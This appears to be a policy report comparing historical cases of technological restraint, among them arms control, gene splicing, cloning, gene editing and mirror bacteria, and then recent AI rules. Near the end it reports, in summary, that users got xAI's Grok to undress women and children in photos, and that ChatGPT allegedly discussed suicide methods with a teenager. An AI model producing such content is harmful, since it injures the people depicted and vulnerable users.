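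The list of countries that built the bomb anyway suggests that security deserves more weight. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea each faced a dangerous enemy and either had no ally they trusted to fight for them or did not want to depend on one. Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, so they had much less to lose by going without. Security promises can be broken, however. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Sweden is better evidence for Robichaud, since it gave up a serious program in the 1960s without belonging to an alliance.

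Nuclear weapons programs are also easier to inspect than biological ones. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, unusual plants, whereas a laboratory can grow anthrax from a sample. Inspectors can still miss a secret plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons program, and the inspection agency then wrote stricter rules, which 140 countries have accepted.

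### The limits left on American and Russian arsenals

The same system did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. They had agreed on some limits, starting with a freeze on long-range missile launchers in 1972, and they made deep cuts after 1991. Scharre and Lamberth point out that complicated rules like the ones in these treaties usually fail in war, but that these rules applied in peacetime and only two countries had to agree to them. Each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite.

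When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, the Soviet Union wanted every installation there open to inspection. The United States refused because inspectors would have found the sensors it used to track Soviet submarines. They settled for observing each other's activities there from a distance, which was enough because a nuclear base on the seabed would be hard to hide.

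As other countries' missiles improved, treaties between the United States and Russia suited both of them less. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, citing threats from North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that a 1987 ban on medium-range missiles did not cover China, then secretly broke it. The United States withdrew from the ban in 2019.

The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended inspections, but said it would stay within the caps. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a binding agreement to replace it. Both countries are still bound by the bans on testing nuclear weapons in the air and on placing them in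 orbit or on the seabed, but these bans don't require them to give up any warheads. China, which has never accepted a limit on its arsenal, had about 600 warheads by 2025 and was building more.

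## Rules adopted before anyone was hurt, in gene splicing, cloning and mirror bacteria

The American ban on CFC sprays in 1978 and the international ban on blinding lasers in 1995 came before anyone could identify a victim. Biologists have several times accepted similar limits on experiments whose dangers nobody had yet seen. Visible harm therefore can't be the only reason people accept rules. Either something else persuaded the people involved, or they had so little to lose that they didn't need much persuading.

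### The pause on gene splicing

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Other scientists asked Berg what would happen if the bacteria got out of the laboratory and into people, and he put off the experiment.

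The technique soon became much easier. By July 1974, researchers had joined toad DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide, and *E. coli* had copied the combined ring. Berg and ten colleagues described this work that month in an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, and asked scientists everywhere to put off the most dangerous experiments until an international meeting could assess them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that used animal tumor viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

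Laboratories compete to publish first, so each had a reason to ignore the pause, but several things made it easier to accept. Few laboratories could do the work, and two of the signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped to invent the method. Cohen supplied the plasmid that many others needed, and asked them to promise not to use it for the most worrying experiments. Most of the laboratories depended on government grants, which scientists might lose if they ignored the pause. Scientists also had little to gain from cheating, because they get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, and publishing would have exposed them. The pause covered only part of the field and lasted about seven months, and nobody was selling a product yet.

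A secret program faces none of these checks. Soviet biologists attended the meeting that ended the pause while their government was expanding its secret germ weapons program.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. According to the National Library of Medicine, 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers who warned them about lawsuits if someone fell ill. The magazine The Scientist calls the meeting "contentious and grueling." Most of the scientists finally agreed that nearly all the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, these included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab.

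In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines for gene-splicing experiments. They set four levels of containment and banned a few experiments outright. Scientists with NIH grants had to follow them, but private companies did not. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none.

By then competition was growing, because the technique could make medicines. In 1978 several groups were racing to produce human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team needed a maximum-containment laboratory to work with the human gene, so it went to Porton Down, a British military research center. The company Genentech built its insulin genes from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover, and was first to produce insulin. The rules had slowed the Harvard team and pushed some of the work abroad, much like leakage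 in industry.

From 1979 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Commercial pressure probably sped this up, but the evidence had changed too. In tests at Fort Detrick, mice that swallowed bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumor-causing virus did not become infected. The NIH had a good reason to relax the guidelines, so nobody can tell from this case whether scientists would have followed strict rules for decades if the danger had been real.

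### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning means making a baby with the same genes as an existing person. A scientist takes the nucleus of a body cell, which holds nearly all its DNA, and puts it into an egg whose nucleus has been removed. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, this way. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

Governments reacted quickly, although nobody had cloned a person. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks, and in 1998 European states opened a treaty against it for signature. Japan's *Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques* took effect in June 2001, and Britain passed a ban that December. The objections were partly about safety, since most cloned animals died before or soon after birth. But many people also thought it would be wrong to make a child as a copy of someone else even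 if cloning were safe.

These bans faced little competitive pressure. A cloned child gives a state no military or economic advantage, and infertile couples have other ways to have children. The United States is a rough test of how much the bans mattered, because it never passed a federal one, though the FDA said that anyone who tried to clone a person would need its permission. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. No one in the United States or elsewhere has shown that they produced a cloned child. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never provided any evidence.

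### Gene-edited babies

Editing the genes of an embryo changes nearly every cell in the resulting person, including eggs or sperm, so the change can pass to later generations. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third edited baby followed. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the children immune to HIV.

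According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025), scientists objected at once that the technique was too new to use in human reproduction. The experiment also met no real medical need. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already keep such men from infecting their children. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practices. Like the scientists of 1974, He had to make his work public to get credit for being first.

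Many countries had banned heritable editing long before He Jiankui's experiment. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) counts 75 that prohibit it, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permits it. The experiment's main effect was to strengthen weak rules. China had only guidelines in 2018 and later made implanting an edited embryo a crime (BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*). Japan's guidelines also banned the practice but carried no penalties (Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos*, 2025). In July 2026 its parliament passed a law with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both (Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*). Its cloning act has the same maximum penalties.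 He's announcement was therefore a focusing event, even though nobody had shown that the children were ill.

Heritable editing is under more commercial pressure than cloning. Undark (2026) describes this pressure as accelerating and names three American startups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. The main barrier in the United States is a clause that Congress has put in its annual spending laws since 2015, which stops the FDA from considering applications to implant edited embryos. NPR (2025) quotes observers who think the Trump administration might loosen the rules. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws on access to unapproved treatments as a way around the federal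 prohibition (*Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, 2026). The practice was still illegal in September 2026 (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026).

The bans have been easy to keep partly because heritable editing has a good substitute. Most couples who might pass on a serious genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. If companies could offer something that testing can't, such as a much lower risk of several common diseases at once, governments would face far more pressure from parents and from clinics abroad.

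### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one because a cell would have to reverse all its molecules at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, warning against ever making mirror bacteria. Some had hoped to build them, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria could be very dangerous.

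They argue that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which recognize germs largely by shape. Before the body can make antibodies, for example, it usually has to cut a germ's proteins into pieces and display them to immune cells, and mirror proteins have resisted this cutting in experiments. Ordinary bacteria constantly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in the same way might survive and multiply. They could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist both in the body and in the wild. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

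They also argued that safeguards would not be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could fairly easily remove that dependence. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror antibiotics, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans.

Other experts are less certain. Participants in a British government roundtable, summarized in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), said the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium might also prevent it from invading cells or causing disease in the usual ways. They thought some existing antibiotics would work against it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would miss a mirror bacterium, and thinks they could do so without building one. His comments appear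 in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), an article in The Biologist.

Scientists seem to have lost little by giving up mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits and says that chemists could make useful mirror molecules without them. But some scientists had been working towards them. The US National Science Foundation gave $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related work. By mid-2025, according to two of the *Science* signatories writing for Think Global Health, all the research they knew of with that goal had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had also signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. They signed it after a meeting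 at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after Berg's meeting there.

No binding rules have followed. Ireland reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for research aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse. A bioethics committee at UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium, but there was no sign of one in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and regulating key technologies later. The UN Scientific Advisory Board advised in March 2026 setting international limits well before anyone can build mirror life. In November *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research institute RAND, still described the policy discussions as emerging and put the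 technology perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

One difficulty is deciding where to draw the line. Drug companies want mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, and Adamala and colleagues want that work to continue, but to stop short of a full set of mirror genes or mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome, the machine that a cell uses to make proteins, falls in between. WHO notes that some scientists consider it a red line, while Fady says that others want it for making drugs. If there is pressure to weaken the restraint, it will probably be over the mirror ribosome, because each step toward making one could be profitable in itself.

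The restraint also has to hold everywhere. In the earlier five-country example, three countries could gain by restraining themselves even if two did not. With mirror bacteria, a single laboratory could undo everyone else's restraint, so voluntary restraint by nearly every scientist protects much less than it seems to. Suppose that 20 laboratories could one day build mirror bacteria, and that each had a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none did so in 20 years would be less than 2 percent. If laws and controls on materials cut each laboratory's yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that none did so would rise to about 67 percent.

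### Counting the technologies nobody built

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks that restraint is more common than people suppose, and has compiled a working list of about 160 candidate cases of delayed or abandoned technologies. His *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes some of them, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, a Soviet computer network, and a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to design, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned.

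Some of the delays he describes had nothing to do with danger. He writes that English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Maas accepts that people dropped some of these technologies because they were useless, too expensive or worse than something else. But he argues that historians also overlook cases of restraint. Once a state has given up a weapon, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. Unbuilt technologies also leave few records, so he thinks his list is probably too short.

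Maas is right that failure is too easy an explanation, but a longer list would not show how common restraint is unless we also counted the dangerous technologies that people built. His list also needs checking case by case. For example, he credits treaties with ending the American weather-control program of the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, after newspapers had exposed the program. States did not sign the treaty against such methods until 1977.

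The best evidence that people chose restraint is that the technology worked, or probably would have, and that someone who could pay for it still wanted it. It also helps to know what the people who stopped it wrote at the time, and whether rivals who did not share their worries went ahead. The table applies the first two of these tests to six cases.

| Technology | Did it work? | Did anyone still want it? | Likely reason for stopping |
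|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961 | No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power | Yes, in the air force | Cost, and long-range missiles did the job |
| US nuclear-powered cruise missile, 1964 | The engine passed ground tests | Few people | Long-range missiles did the job better, and it would have spread radiation along its route |
| US rainmaking over Southeast Asia, 1972 | Disputed | Probably, in the military | Mostly exposure and protest |
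| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Yes | Yes, many laboratories | Restraint |
| Gene-edited babies | Partly | Yes, several startups | Restraint, but most parents have a substitute |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | A few scientists, until 2024 | Restraint, with little to give up |

### What took the place of a victim

Gene splicing and mirror bacteria became a public concern because experts said they were dangerous, and people found the warnings more convincing because some of these experts stood to lose from limits on the work. Berg was asking for limits on his own field, and some of the *Science* signatories were giving up their own research goal. Not everyone sees the mirror warning this way. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, notes that mainstream public agencies paid for the early science, while charities concerned with human extinction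 have backed much of the recent alarm.

The experts also compared the new danger to one people already understood. Berg's critics could picture a tumor virus spreading through a common gut bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators. These comparisons probably persuaded scientists more than the public, but the people who had to stop their experiments in 1974 were mostly scientists.

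Moral objections played a larger part in the regulation of cloning than of gene splicing. They have also lasted longer than experts' fears about gene splicing, because evidence that a technique is safe doesn't show that it is morally acceptable. When tests suggested that recombinant bacteria were fairly safe, the NIH relaxed its rules. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, which made human cloning look more feasible, but governments did not loosen their bans in response.

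Expert warnings and familiar comparisons are not enough to keep a profitable product off the market. Hamilton and Henderson warned against leaded petrol in 1925, but it was still sold.

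## How well the three features predict the outcome across fifteen cases

The refinery deaths of 1924, the ozone hole and the bombing of cities suggest different answers about how much the kind of harm matters. Scoring the main cases by the same rules allows a rough comparison.

### Scoring the cases

The scores are this report's own judgments. Each harm scores low, medium or high on visibility, concentration and physicality, as defined in the first section, based on what people knew when governments adopted or refused the rule. If the harm had not happened yet, visibility is low, and the other two scores describe the harm people expected.

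A case counts as lasting restraint only if it passes all three tests of success from the same section. Violations by a few minor competitors do not disqualify it.

The rival predictors are yes-or-no questions. A cheap substitute existed if most of the main competitors could do nearly the same job another way at little extra cost, or thought the thing was of little use. There was a gain from acting alone if at least one main competitor would have benefited from stopping while its rivals continued. Breaches were observable if outsiders could detect a serious breach without relying on what the violator told them.

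| Case and date of rule | Visibility | Concentration | Physicality | Binding rule | Conduct changed | Change lasted | Cheap substitute or little use | Gain from acting alone | Breaches observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US, 1985) | Medium | Low | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs (1987) | Medium | Low | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
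| Greenhouse gases (1997) | Medium | Low | Medium | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unsafe medicines (US, 1938) | High | High | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asbestos (France, 1997) | Medium | Medium | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tobacco (2003) | Medium | Low | High | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poison gas (1925) | High | High | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
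| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | High | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Land mines (1997) | High | Medium | High | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Medium | Medium | High | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons (1968) | High | High | High | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear tests in the air (1963) | Medium | Low | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
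| City bombing (1923) | High | High | High | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930) | High | High | High | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA (US, 1976) | Low | Low | High | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Restraint lasted in seven of the fifteen cases. Some of these results depend on which rule is chosen. The American asbestos ban of 1989 would have the same six scores as the French ban, but a court struck most of it down. The six predictors cannot explain that difference, which came from the wording of a statute.

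### Counting hits and misses

A feature predicts a case correctly if it is rated high (or yes) and restraint lasted, or if it is rated lower (or no) and restraint did not last. Visibility was high in six cases. Restraint lasted in two of them, medicines and poison gas, and failed in the other four, land mines, nuclear weapons, city bombing and submarine attacks. Visibility was low or medium in the remaining nine cases, where restraint lasted in five and failed in four. Visibility therefore predicted the outcome correctly in 2 + 4 = 6 of the 15 cases.

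| Predictor | High or yes, and restraint lasted | High or yes, but it did not last | Lower or no, but restraint lasted | Lower or no, and it did not last | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Concentration | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Physicality | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| Cheap substitute or little use | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Gain from acting alone | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
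| Breaches observable | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 |

Predicting that restraint would fail every time gives the right answer in eight of the fifteen cases, and none of the three features does better. Counting medium scores as high doesn't help, because each feature is then right seven times. Tossing a coin for each case would get ten or more right about 15 percent of the time, so even the result for acting alone could easily be luck. Visibility's low score could also be luck, so it isn't evidence that a visible harm makes restraint less likely.

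Whether a cheap substitute existed predicts the outcome far better than the three features do, most clearly among cases with similar harms. Five cases score high on all three features: medicines, poison gas, nuclear weapons, city bombing and submarine attacks. Restraint lasted for medicines and gas, where it required little sacrifice, and failed for the other three, which governments thought they needed. Leaded petrol, CFCs, tobacco and nuclear tests in the air all score medium on visibility, low on concentration and high on physicality. Restraint lasted for all of them except tobacco, the only one without a cheap substitute.

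Biological weapons are the only case the three features predict wrongly. The United States and Britain saw little use for them, but the Soviet Union disagreed and could hide its program. This is also the only case in which breaches were hard to observe, so the fifteen cases provide little evidence about how much verification matters in general.

Countries gain from acting alone mostly when the harm is domestic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar distinction between pesticides, seat belts and tobacco, which a government can largely control within its borders, and climate change and computing, which cross borders. Poison gas, blinding lasers and nuclear tests in the air are the only cases in which restraint lasted even though no main competitor would have gained by stopping alone. They are therefore the best candidates for rules that overcame competitive pressure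 between states, but the states gave up little in all three.

### Rescoring two doubtful cases

Blinding lasers score low on visibility because nobody had yet used one in battle. But a high score would also be reasonable, because eye doctors had described the injury and anyone could imagine it.

Recombinant DNA counts as a failure because the NIH guidelines never bound private companies and did not last. But a rule that ends when people no longer need it could count as a success.

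The middle column below reflects both changes. The last column uses the original scores but takes the weapon outcomes from Scharre and Lamberth, who judged dozens of attempts at arms control. They agree with the table on five of its eight weapon cases. They rate the other three, the bans on land mines and biological weapons and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, as "generally successful, with some exceptions." They wrote in 2022, before five countries left the mine treaty.

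| Predictor | Original count | Lasers and recombinant DNA rescored | With the 2022 verdicts on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Concentration | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Physicality | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Cheap substitute or little use | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Gain from acting alone | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Breaches observable | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The substitute feature still ranks first and visibility still ranks last or joint last, while the order in between changes. Physicality rises to 11 correct predictions in the last column only because nearly every case is physical and ten cases now count as successes, so guessing success every time would get ten right.

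### What a list of famous cases leaves out

In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argued from case studies that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than Europe's until about 1990, and that Europe's were generally stricter after that. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues object that he had picked cases that stood out. They had listed 2,878 risks, drawn 100 at random and compared how early and how strictly the United States and Europe regulated each one between 1970 and 2004. Only five of the 100 showed the reversal. The most common pattern was that both were equally strict.

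Vogel replied that he had meant only important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues then counted at least 80 business-caused risks in their sample, and the five reversals were about 6 percent of those. Vogel still has a point about importance, since a random draw gives a trivial risk the same weight as tobacco. But a random sample can show how common a pattern is, which a set of memorable cases can't do.

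The fifteen cases have the same weakness as Vogel's. Most are famous because people fought over a rule, and 13 ended with a binding one, so they do little to explain why some harms never lead to one. This selection may hide a real effect of physicality. If harms that involve only lost money or opportunities rarely lead to a famous campaign, physicality matters a great deal, but a list of famous campaigns would not show it.

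The list also leaves out cases where states showed restraint without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether states keep it, and they cite weapons, such as neutron bombs, that the superpowers held back from by tacit understanding. The list omits the unbuilt weapons that Maas described in Verfassungsblog as well, so it probably makes restraint look rarer than it is.

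Choosing cases because restraint happened has the opposite problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people gave up a valuable technology because they were concerned it would harm others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three: nuclear power, research on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Social norms and strict regulators held all three back, although the value at stake was hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

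AI Impacts itself questions how strongly anyone was tempted in these cases, so they may be weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that the cost of stopping decides the outcome. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as better health, and faster trials of covid vaccines might have saved many lives without earning the makers much more. Companies are under little competitive pressure to use a technology if they can't collect the gain from it.

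### Scores that depend on one another

All six cases with high visibility also have high physicality, and five have high concentration. Fifteen cases are too few to separate the effects of features that occur together so often. Five of the six high-visibility cases are weapons, and no parliament can bind all the armies that might use them. Visibility might predict the outcome better in a list of purely commercial harms.

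The features can also change the rival predictors. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers they caught with one. Revulsion at the wound had made the weapon dangerous to carry, so Germany gained by giving it up even if no other country did.

Hindsight probably inflates the count for the cheap substitute most. Once an army has given up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that the weapon was never much use. Scharre and Lamberth note that the threat of gas alone has military value, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing and spoil their aim. Land mines have the opposite problem, since they score as useful but many governments in the late 1990s thought they could do without them. Reversing both scores would cut the substitute's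 count from 14 to 12, which is still the highest of the three.

Recombinant DNA shows how easily a scorer can protect a favorite theory. If the case counts as a success, the substitute feature predicts one fewer outcome correctly. A scorer could easily reverse that by deciding that weakened bacteria were a cheap substitute for ordinary ones, since they let most of the work continue. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, scored how open six British systems of regulation were to the public and admitted that such scoring is "certainly not an exact science." In a fairer test, one person would score the harms and another, who had not seen those scores, would judge the outcomes.

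People at the time also misjudge how useful a technology will be. The delegates who restricted bombing from balloons in 1899 did not foresee how hard it would be to defend a city against air attack. So the best predictor in hindsight may be much harder to use in advance.

### Why Britain neglected radon

Studies of ordinary risks give a better idea of what happens when nobody campaigns. *The Government of Risk* (Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, 2001) examines why governments regulate some risks aggressively and others modestly. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) lists the book's nine British cases: dangerous dogs, radon at home and at work, benzene in the air and at work, released child sex offenders, traffic on local roads, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water. The book considers the type of risk, public attitudes, organized interests, and how officials gather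 information, set standards and change behavior. It finds no uniform British approach.

Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999), in *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, tested the theory that the state steps in only where people can't easily learn about a risk, avoid it or sue over it. Only one of their four cases, dangerous dogs, fitted the theory, and not completely. Some risks got more regulation than predicted and others less. Public opinion and well-organized interest groups both seemed to matter, and they sometimes pulled in opposite directions. The fifteen-case table has no column for organized interests, although they clearly mattered for tobacco and fossil fuels.

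Workplace radon is the most useful of these cases, because a cheap remedy was not enough. Britain had required employers to control the gas since 1985. *Neglected Risk Regulation* (Rothstein, 2002) reports an expert's estimate that radon caused as many as 250 deaths a year, about as many as workplace accidents did. A test cost £160 on average and fixing a building £1,500. When one council asked 500 businesses to test, it had to serve formal notices on only 18. Yet fewer than 10,000 of 110,000 workplaces had tested.

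By the measures in the table, radon had a cheap remedy, a benefit that did not depend on other countries, and a simple way to check compliance. These three rival predictors all point to success, and only radon's low visibility points to failure. Rothstein found that general inspectors often did not know about the gas, and one official said that inspectors' "eyes light up" when they hear about the 250 deaths. Rothstein also found that inspectors thought an employer was less to blame for a natural gas than for a danger the business had created.

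Nobody sells radon or competes to use it, so the case can't show whether visibility overcomes competitive pressure. It suggests, though, that visibility matters earlier, when officials decide what to work on. John Adams, a geographer, offered a simpler explanation in Times Higher Education's *Demoting the ruler of shaky kingdom* (2002). Some scientists doubted that ordinary levels of radon caused much cancer, so perhaps officials ignored it because the risk was small. But a large English study had by then supported the usual view that radon is dangerous, and Rothstein's inspectors had mostly not weighed the evidence.

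The American EPA came to a similar conclusion about itself after its staff compared the sizes of the risks it was responsible for. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* reports that the agency had followed public perceptions instead of putting most of its resources into the largest risks.

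## Which AI harms have produced rules so far

British inspectors neglected radon partly because hardly anyone noticed it. Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are just as hard to notice, while others have been on the front page. Recent AI law is therefore a fairer test than the fifteen cases in one way, since it includes harms that have led to almost no rules. But it is also a weaker test, because hardly any of these laws is more than two years old and it is too early to judge whether they will last.

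### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to make a deepfake nude from an ordinary photo of her and shared it on Snapchat. Her family spent about nine months trying to get the pictures removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which passed the House 409–2. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

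The law makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Websites must also remove the pictures and any copies within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprinted notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rule.

Hardly anyone argued that the law would put American companies at a disadvantage. Meta, Google and Snap supported it. Most large sites already banned such pictures, so the rule required few changes from them. The main objection came from free-speech groups, which feared that sites would remove lawful pictures because they would not have time to check each complaint.

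The duty to remove pictures took effect in May 2026, and the FTC promptly sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In June the Justice Department seized sites that had published fake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

Companies have resisted more when a rule applied to the software itself. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photos. Techdirt, a technology blog, reports that police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok and that many people are suing xAI. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, and in July 2026 xAI asked a court to strike down the ban as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks people should shun such tools, but he agrees with xAI that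 the law is far too broad.

### Chatbots and the safety of children

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, saying its chatbot, ChatGPT, had discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

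The chatbot companies had stored the conversations, which gave these families evidence that asbestos widows lacked. But transcripts can't show what a troubled teenager would have done without the chatbot, and nobody has reliably measured how many deaths chatbots have contributed to.

In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, the first broad state law on companion chatbots. Since January 2026 the law has required companies to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Companies must also remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and take steps to keep sexual material from them. Families can sue over violations. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026.

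On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. Industry groups said the bill would deprive young people of useful tools. Newsom thought it might amount to a complete ban for children, and said they needed to learn to use AI safely.

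Character.AI lost less by acting alone than the industry's warnings might suggest. In November 2025, before SB 243 took effect, it stopped letting children have open-ended conversations with its characters. It was facing several lawsuits by then, so the restriction may have cost it less than continuing to allow those conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and others.

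### Job losses

Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to others since late 2022. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole workforce that autumn and found no clear disruption. Workers who lose their jobs can seldom show that AI was the reason, since interest rates or falling sales could also explain a layoff.

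Almost no law limits replacing workers with AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if automation contributed. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report such layoffs to the federal government, but their bill would not limit the layoffs, and Congress has not passed it.

The competitive argument against regulation is stronger for job loss than for deepfakes or chatbots. A company that keeps its staff while rivals automate has higher costs, and lower labor costs are much of what AI companies sell. Refrigerator makers could remove CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but a rule that stopped AI from replacing workers would remove one of the main reasons to buy it.

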